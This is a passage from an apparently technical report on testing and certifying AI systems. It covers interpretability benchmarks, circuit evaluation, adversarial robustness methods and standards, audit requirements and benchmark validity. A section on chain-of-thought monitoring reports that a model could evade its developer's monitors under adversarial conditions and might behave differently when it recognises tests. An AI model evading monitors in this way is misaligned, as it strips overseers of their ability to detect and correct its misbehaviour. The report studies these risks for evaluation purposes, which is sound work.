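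Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most earlier work had judged designs by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but designs that improved on that measure did not reliably improve on the other tests. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse than its rivals at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsity levels. Its advantage in removing unwanted correlations appeared in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M, so the ranking also depended on the model. The researchers declined to combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

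Results on practical tasks have been worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels noisy. It also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported negative results on a safety-relevant task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

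Karvonen and colleagues required every metric in SAEBench to be deterministic and reproducible. Chanin ran six evaluations five times each on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The most consistent, a concept-detection test that draws on 113 datasets, varied by about 0.2%. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected, was not repeatable even within one laboratory. Its score averaged 0.094 when it removed 50 latents, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.

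Chanin also built artificial activations from known features to check the proxies against the truth. Spurious Correlation Removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. He advises against using two of the metrics, including this one. The others broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of similar SAEs were almost unrelated (0.08). Chanin believes more datasets and better-designed probes can solve the problem. The performance of the 113-dataset test supports this view, although even that test had trouble separating variants of one design.

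### Good scores from random networks

A more basic check is whether the proxies can detect that a model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the earlier sanity checks for saliency maps. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models.

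The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described what activated each latent, and the score measured how well a language model could use that description to identify the tokens that activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that replaced every token with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the metric could detect some differences.

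Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce easily described latents even from a random network, probably because text has structure of its own and the network preserves some of it. A latent that responds to a single word, for example, is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in the random networks they did not. SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but a high average score for descriptions is not evidence that they have.

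In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the language model. They froze parts of the SAE at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. In one baseline, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for some learning.

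The experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. It used activations of 100 numbers each, generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design that reconstructed the activations reasonably well found only 3 of the 3,200. Artificial data can show which designs work when the assumptions hold, but not whether real models meet those assumptions.

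### A common test for circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), was designed to compare methods from across the field rather than SAEs alone. Its four tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Anyone can submit a method, and the organisers score it on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune the method to the answers.

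One track asks for circuits. The evaluator runs the model on a sentence and on a counterfactual version with, say, different names, then copies activations from the counterfactual run into every component outside the proposed circuit. If the answer barely changes, the circuit accounts for the behaviour. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

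f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ means that the evaluator has replaced every component. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the preference, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

But a score of 1 is not obviously the best. Suppose the full model's preference is 4, the empty circuit's is 0, and a circuit that leaves out some unhelpful components reaches 5. Its faithfulness is 1.25. That is an improvement on 1 if the aim is to find the parts that make the model good at the task, but an error of 0.25 if the aim is to learn what the model actually does, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies used one notion, the other or a mixture, and they split faithfulness into two metrics. Both average over many circuit sizes, so the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

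The benchmark separates good methods from bad ones. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 or 0.03 for circuits found by several of the methods. On the harder science questions, the lowest distance was 0.18. Mueller and colleagues also included a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the best method ranked a real connection above an irrelevant one about 81% of the time.

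The other track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular intermediate result. To add 17 and 25, a model might compute a carried 1. If it does, and the evaluator replaces that 1 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect. The table gives results at each method's best layer.

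| Method | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | Carried 1, Gemma 2 | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose | 88 | 84 | 35 | 65 |
| Plain activation numbers | 80 | 82 | 43 | 58 |
| SAE latents | 70 | 67 | 44 | 55 |

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents were no better overall than the raw activations they were supposed to clarify. Training directions to match a chosen intermediate result usually helped, but the researcher has to guess in advance which intermediate result the model uses. The low scores for the carried 1 in addition could mean either that the method failed to find the carry or that the model adds in some other way.

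*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that other teams have since improved on the benchmark's results. They got better at locating circuits by combining several methods and filtering out unstable components, and at locating intermediate results by allowing non-linear transformations. MIB still ranks methods without setting a pass mark, and the largest model it includes has 8 billion parameters.

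### Many explanations of one network

All this assumes there is one correct circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several methods produce these outputs through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts either.

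In one neural network, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the neurons responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

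Two auditors could therefore each present a flawless circuit for the same network and still disagree about how it works. This is worse than the dispute over Shapley values, where the auditors disagreed because they had followed different conventions.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, and their evidence on scale is mixed. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so it may have less unused capacity than an XOR network, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to find out.

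Related evidence comes from larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which seeks stability guarantees for circuits, notes that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit. It cites a finding that even paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes the circuits found by EAP-IG, the family of methods that did best in MIB's circuit track. A test standard could specify the exact prompts so that two laboratories would get the same circuit, but their agreement would depend on those prompts and would be little evidence of how the model behaves on other wordings.

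One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and allows people to control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this position defensible, provided that researchers state which goal they are pursuing. It seems the better position for certification, because a laboratory can measure prediction and control.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person or another model can read these steps for signs of misconduct without a dictionary of the model's internal features or a map of its circuits.

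OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-6 Astra defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior", according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A chain of thought can misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still mention a forbidden step. It can also be accurate in everything it includes but omit that step.

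To measure monitorability, an evaluator needs scenarios in which the model sometimes misbehaves, an independent record of when it did, and a monitor that tries to identify those runs. The score depends on all three. Suppose one monitor flags 80 of 100 runs with misbehaviour and 10 of 100 without. If a more capable monitor reads the same text and flags 95 of the first group and 10 of the second, the model looks more monitorable even though it has not changed. Anyone writing a standard would have to specify the monitor and decide what to do when better ones appear.

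OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. The system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

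OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decrease, and comparing two models on the same in-house tests gives reasonable evidence that there was one. The comparison does not allow a buyer to compare Astra with another company's model. The better conduct is also hard to interpret, because to the extent that evaluators relied on written reasoning to spot violations, a model whose reasoning reveals less would appear to commit fewer of them.

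Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, had alarmed several safety experts. They worried mainly, and less about Astra itself, that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would partly govern design, since it would favour models that reason in readable text over those that reason in their activations. That may be sensible, but companies would have to give up an efficient architecture.

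### What an outside laboratory would need

Suppose a developer reports, before releasing a model, that it found a latent that is active when the model deceives people, and that the latent stayed inactive throughout testing. To repeat the result, another laboratory would need the model's weights, the layer, the prompts, the activation threshold and the SAE. If it trained its own SAE on the same data, it might not find the latent. Chanin cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. If it used the developer's SAE, it could confirm the calculation, but any defect in that SAE would affect its result too. One such defect, absorption, could leave the latent inactive during some kinds of deception, just as the "mammal" latent is inactive for pigs. The model might also have recognised the tests and behaved differently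 in them.

A claim about the effect of an intervention would be easier to check. The developer could state, for example, that suppressing a direction in the model's activations cuts the rate of false statements on a hidden set of prompts from 20% to below 5%, and lowers scores on unrelated tasks by no more than one point. A testing laboratory would need the weights, the direction and the prompts to check this, but would not have to know whether the direction is a true feature or whether other circuits explain the same behaviour. The result would still not show that the model has no other way to deceive.

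Some of what such tests need already exists. MIB's private test set plays a role similar to that of the NIST server that generates inputs for cipher validation. A laboratory could calibrate its methods on models with a planted circuit and on artificial activations with known features. However, Chanin warns that a metric that passes on artificial data may still be wrong on a real model.

Researchers have not agreed on what interpretability tests should be for. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims, and they also describe six research programmes with different goals. Pragmatic researchers want tools that improve results on safety tasks, and a laboratory could compare those tools with simpler methods such as prompting. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of how a model works. It is much harder to say how to measure their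 success, since even the XOR network has thousands of accounts that fit it perfectly.

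## Robustness and the need to say against what

A laboratory can test robustness without looking inside a model, by changing the input, running the system again and checking whether the result is still good enough. This makes robustness easier to standardise than interpretability, provided that someone first decides which changes to make. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the international technical report on the robustness of neural networks, does not specify these changes. It defines a robust AI system as one that performs as well as usual "under any circumstances". No laboratory can test for that, because nobody can list all the circumstances and every system fails in some of them.

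*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a robustness claim is incomplete until it states which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what"), which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what") and how large a drop is tolerable.

### How the use decides the test

The same change can ruin one system and barely matter to another. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless. Blocking some harmless videos matters less. A shop may care more about recall, the share of shoplifters the system catches, and tolerate false alarms. Suppose a change in lighting lowers precision from 95% to 80% in both systems but doesn't affect recall. The share of unsuitable videos among those that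 reach children rises from one in twenty to one in five, while the shop's guards have to respond to more false alarms.

The relevant changes also depend on the use and the type of data. Deliberate attacks matter for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Images can contain noise, blur and the effects of bad weather, while text can contain typos, substituted words and shifts in style.

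Two cases from Tamponi and colleagues show that robustness tests can measure very different things even when the systems are similar. Both cases use convolutional neural networks to detect disease in medical images, and both measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In the first, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier for tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A hospital that knew only how well the tuberculosis classifier resisted attacks could not infer how well it would work on patients from another country.

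The difference partly reflects what each team expected to go wrong. Tampering is a plausible risk where slides pass through a digital workflow, but someone could also tamper with X-rays, which are digital files too. A standard would have to specify when a developer may leave out a threat and how large a fall in AUROC is acceptable. Tamponi and colleagues say the tolerance should be smaller where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions, but they don't propose a number.

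### Deliberate attacks and natural change

The kidney-cancer tests concern adversarial robustness, which is stability under changes designed to cause an error. The tuberculosis tests concern natural robustness, which is stability under changes that arise on their own, such as a new scanner or a different patient population.

Natural robustness is usually an average over the changes that occur, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst change available. Suppose 1,000 slightly different versions of an X-ray are equally likely to reach a model, and the model misreads one of them. The model is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the version will choose the one it misreads, so the model always fails on this X-ray against that attacker.

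Researchers have a compact definition for the adversarial case. A classifier f is robust at an input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, measured by a rule called a norm, and ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each changes by 8 of the original levels, the ℓ∞ size is 8/255, or about 0.03, but the ℓ2 size is about 12. A robustness figure is therefore incomplete without its norm.

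The definition requires only that the answer stay the same, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" meets it. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both in their original form and under every allowed change.

### A guarantee with an exact boundary

For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no allowed change to the input alters the answer. This is called certified robustness, which means a mathematical guarantee rather than a certificate from an independent body. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the exact guarantee for randomized smoothing, a method that others had proposed shortly before.

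Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier. The system makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. The result of the vote cannot change as long as the ℓ2 size of the attacker's change is below

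R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula has a geometric explanation. A change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. If 90% of the copies lie on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, which is a distance of 0.64. A move of that length puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the same information cannot guarantee the result against any larger change, because there is always a classifier with the same two probabilities whose vote would flip.

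Within a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64, an attacker can change a single value by 163 levels out of 255, or change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.42 of a level, which nobody could see. The guarantee doesn't cover fog that lightens every value by 10 levels, which would have an ℓ2 size of about 15, roughly 24 times the radius. Nor does it cover rotating a photograph by a few degrees, which shifts the edges of every object and usually exceeds the radius as well. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites later versions of the method for image transformations and for patches, but a guarantee of this kind still covers only the changes that its designers specified.

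Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Their guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection used to test image classifiers, took 110 seconds. For everyday use, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker could raise that share, because the guarantee rules out a different answer but doesn't rule out no answer.

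The method still meets more of the requirements for a certificate than any interpretability test does. It measures a defined quantity, and two laboratories with the same model, noise level and images should get nearly the same figure. But it provides no basis for choosing which radius to require. A hospital that can list the scanners its images come from would still struggle to say what ℓ2 radius it needs.

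### Why a failed attack proves little

Most systems have no such guarantee, so testers attack them and count the failures. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original input and calculates which small change to each value would most increase the model's error. It takes a step in that direction, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went too far, and repeats, sometimes 1,000 times.

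A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because it was poor. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit.

Some defences stop PGD without removing the weakness it exploits. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of ten before it classifies an image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the model but ignore it when calculating the gradient, which gives PGD a direction again. An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive.

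Researchers have repeatedly announced defences that failed once someone adapted an attack to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this history. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on a form of gradient masking, and circumvented all seven.

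In response, the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although the original teams had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. Some teams had combined their defence with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

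Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they published the results for every defence they selected, and all but one of the original teams, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, but finding them took careful study of each defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and that no single attack would have broken all thirteen.

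The writers of a standard robustness test may have to choose between a fixed attack and one tailored to each model. A fixed attack lets laboratories reproduce each other's results, but developers can build models that resist only that attack. A tailored attack is harder to prepare for, but its result depends on the skill of whoever designs it, so two competent laboratories may report different figures for the same model.

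### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The nearest thing to a standard test, AutoAttack, appeared a month later in Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so users don't have to tune them. Two are versions of PGD that use different measures of the model's error. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so it can work where gradient masking stops the others.

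AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly and two attacks each succeed on 40 of them, with 20 images fooled by both. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%.

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public ranking on AutoAttack. It fixes the task (image classification), the norm (ℓ∞ or ℓ2), the attack and the kinds of model that may enter, and ranks models separately on common corruptions. The benchmark's paper reports results for more than 120 models. To avoid relying only on an automated attack, the organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard shows each defence's AutoAttack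 result next to the best available estimate of its robustness. A certification scheme could do the same, using the fixed test for comparison and lowering the score whenever someone finds a better attack. It would then need a rule for what happens to certified products already on sale.

RobustBench covers only image classification. A language model needs to be tested against a different set of inputs, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its restrictions. Even for images, RobustBench's adversarial rankings don't cover rotations or stickers placed on objects, and they don't set a pass mark.

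Researchers also disagree about how large a change to allow. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the default limit of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is unrealistically strong, because even simple programs can detect the altered images almost perfectly. It also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The first objection matters for systems that include a detector, but an attacker who knows about the detector can adapt to it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors. The second is a bigger problem for a standard, because the same setting tests small and large images with different severity.

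*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, used a milder combination of attacks than AutoAttack for its main results, because nearly all models without training against attacks fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Buyers can't use a test to compare ordinary products if almost all of them fail it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses AutoAttack but reports results at four attack sizes, from 1/255 to 8/255. Reporting several sizes seems better for a standard than reporting only one, because buyers can see where a system starts to fail.

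*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the attacks have run to completion, and the variety of its attacks. But *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) warns that robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to how testers configure and implement an attack.

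Implementation is a separate source of error, since two implementations of the same attack can find different numbers of weaknesses. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which tests the attacks instead of the models, much as a testing laboratory calibrates its instruments before using them. It runs different implementations under one protocol and ranks them by how well they reveal a model's worst case. The paper refers to the AI Act's robustness requirements and raises the question of how far the tests used to certify robustness can be trusted. AttackBench can identify the strongest available attack, but it cannot show whether a stronger one exists.

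### The price in accuracy

Making a model more robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In randomized smoothing, for example, adding more noise allows larger guarantees but hides detail that the classifier needs. The table gives some of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Accuracy certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
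| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers can make changes up to an ℓ2 size of 1.0, and a prediction under attack counts as correct only if it has a guarantee. The classifier with σ = 0.25 has no guarantees at that radius, because even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the formula gives a radius of only about 0.95. Compared with it, the classifier with σ = 0.5 loses 10 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 37 points on attacked ones, so it gives more correct answers overall only if attackers tamper with more than about 21% of the inputs. A filter under constant attack might therefore benefit from the larger σ, but a hospital that never faces an attack would only lose accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, even though some usually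 do more harm than others.

The evidence on adversarial training supports the same conclusion, though with more exceptions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a persistent trade-off between accuracy on clean and on attacked inputs, and says that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and does not protect against kinds of attack that were not used in training. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, proof and practical robustness. Tamponi and colleagues cite work in which the choice of architecture reduced the trade-off. They also cite batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

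*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports gains on both measures, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. But a method can improve on earlier adversarial training in both respects and still produce a model that is less accurate on clean images than one trained for accuracy alone. As long as some trade-off remains, people who set a minimum robustness in a standard are also making a decision about accuracy, and the right decision differs between a hospital and a content filter.

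### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

The main international series on robustness is ISO/IEC 24029, which covers how to assess it in neural networks. Part 1 is the technical report that contains the phrase "any circumstances". It surveys methods and sets no requirements, so a provider can't use it to find out which test to run or what score to reach. It lists measures of performance, such as accuracy, precision and recall, and sorts assessment methods into three families. Statistical methods check that performance falls only by a limited amount compared with performance on an unchanged reference set. Formal methods provide mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

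Part 2 covers only formal methods. According to BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a page from the British national standards body, its scope is how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties. Someone still has to choose which property to prove and against which set of changes. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact formal methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. These methods suit small networks with a narrow task, like the ones researchers have verified for aircraft collision avoidance.

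Part 3 could add tests and metrics. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues described it as planned and expected it to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. They doubted that one document could give enough detail for every context. At that time, part 1 was the only international robustness standard the European bodies had adopted, and part 2 was awaiting adoption. An adopted standard gives a presumption of conformity only if it is also cited in the Official Journal.

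The series covers only neural networks because its title limits it to them. There is probably also a technical reason. Many attacks need gradients, and many proofs work through a network layer by layer, so these methods don't transfer directly to a decision tree or a set of rules. But some methods don't need this restriction. The guarantee from randomized smoothing holds for any classifier, and anyone can compare a decision tree's accuracy on data from two hospitals.

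Other kinds of model raise the same questions, but a test for neural networks would sometimes handle them badly. Suppose a lender's decision tree rejects applicants who earn less than €30,000. One more euro of income can then change the decision for an applicant just below the threshold. By the formal definition, the tree is not robust at that point, even though the lender intended this result. A standard for such systems would have to distinguish changes that should affect a decision from those that should not. A standard for neural networks would have to do the same, because a small mark on an X-ray may be dust or a tumour.

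Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, and harmonised standards have to supply the detail. The Commission has asked the standards bodies for concrete, verifiable specifications, including at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose. In a report, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, prefers a few horizontal requirements that are still clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible for robustness and propose adding domain-specific standards.

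### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

A robustness audit has to judge whether the evidence, including logs, documents and the results of tests run under stated conditions, supports a developer's claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what any framework for these audits should contain. They call the items meta-requirements because each specifies what an audit must address but leaves the method open.

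The review started with 2,890 records, mostly from three academic databases, and kept 74 studies after screening and a quality check. It derived 43 meta-requirements from those studies and grouped them into 16 categories. Some concern the test itself, such as stating the system boundary and the disturbances, and justifying any exclusions. Others concern the auditor's independence and access, the quality of the data, monitoring after release, and the events that should trigger a new assessment.

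The team then invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each item, and kept 128 valid responses. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The study counted an item as strongly supported if at least 75% of respondents agreed with it and its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Of the 43 items, 41 met both conditions. The two that fell just short were one on prioritizing stakeholders by risk and one on changes to training that make a model more robust.

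Two respondents also pointed out, independently, that none of the 43 items dealt adequately with parts of a system that come from another company, such as an external model, dataset, software library or cloud service. Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th item, which requires auditors to identify these dependencies, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. This is a serious omission for a literature that has mostly tested models one at a time. If a company builds a claims-handling tool on a model that it reaches over the internet, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the earlier robustness results then no longer describe the tool.

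The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Some items, such as checking data quality, are also easy to agree with. The literature search required words such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", so it probably missed technical work on robustness. The 44th item came out of the survey, so nobody has rated it.

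About 83% of respondents agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, but in written comments several warned against imposing identical tools and methods on every context. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore advise standards and certification bodies not to mandate a single test, metric or threshold. They would standardise how a developer states and supports a claim, including the terminology, the minimum evidence, the auditor's competence and the rules for reassessment. They would also require a justification for each choice of method.

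An auditor could check whether such a justification exists, but judging whether it is good enough takes expertise, and two auditors may disagree. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried their list in a real audit or compared the conclusions of several auditors applying it to the same system.

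## Why tests of general-purpose models do not stay valid

An auditor applying Owotogbe and colleagues' list to a chatbot would need test results. Many exist, but they are hard to rely on when the system is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. Some tests never measured what their names suggest, and others stopped doing so once models learned the answers or the questions became too easy for them.

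### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects the property the test is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. Nobody can directly observe "reasoning" or "safety" in an AI model either, so someone has to choose tasks to stand in for them. A test can be reproducible and still lack construct validity, since two laboratories that measure the wrong thing in the same way will agree.

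*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those, and 29 experts checked and coded the rest. The experts recorded each benchmark's phenomenon, task, metric and claims. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

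About 78% of the papers defined their phenomenon, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested (the definition of "harmlessness", for example). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. AIME, a mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on them may still fail with larger numbers.

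These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out newer benchmarks and companies' private tests. But most papers did not report uncertainty, and checking for that takes little judgement.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. For convergent validity, scores on benchmarks of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should rise and fall together. For discriminant validity, those scores should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores for other abilities. A certifier could apply both checks to safety tests. If several "honesty" benchmarks correlated no more strongly with one another than with a mathematics exam, the certifier would have little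 reason to certify a model as honest based on any of them.

### Inputs without a boundary

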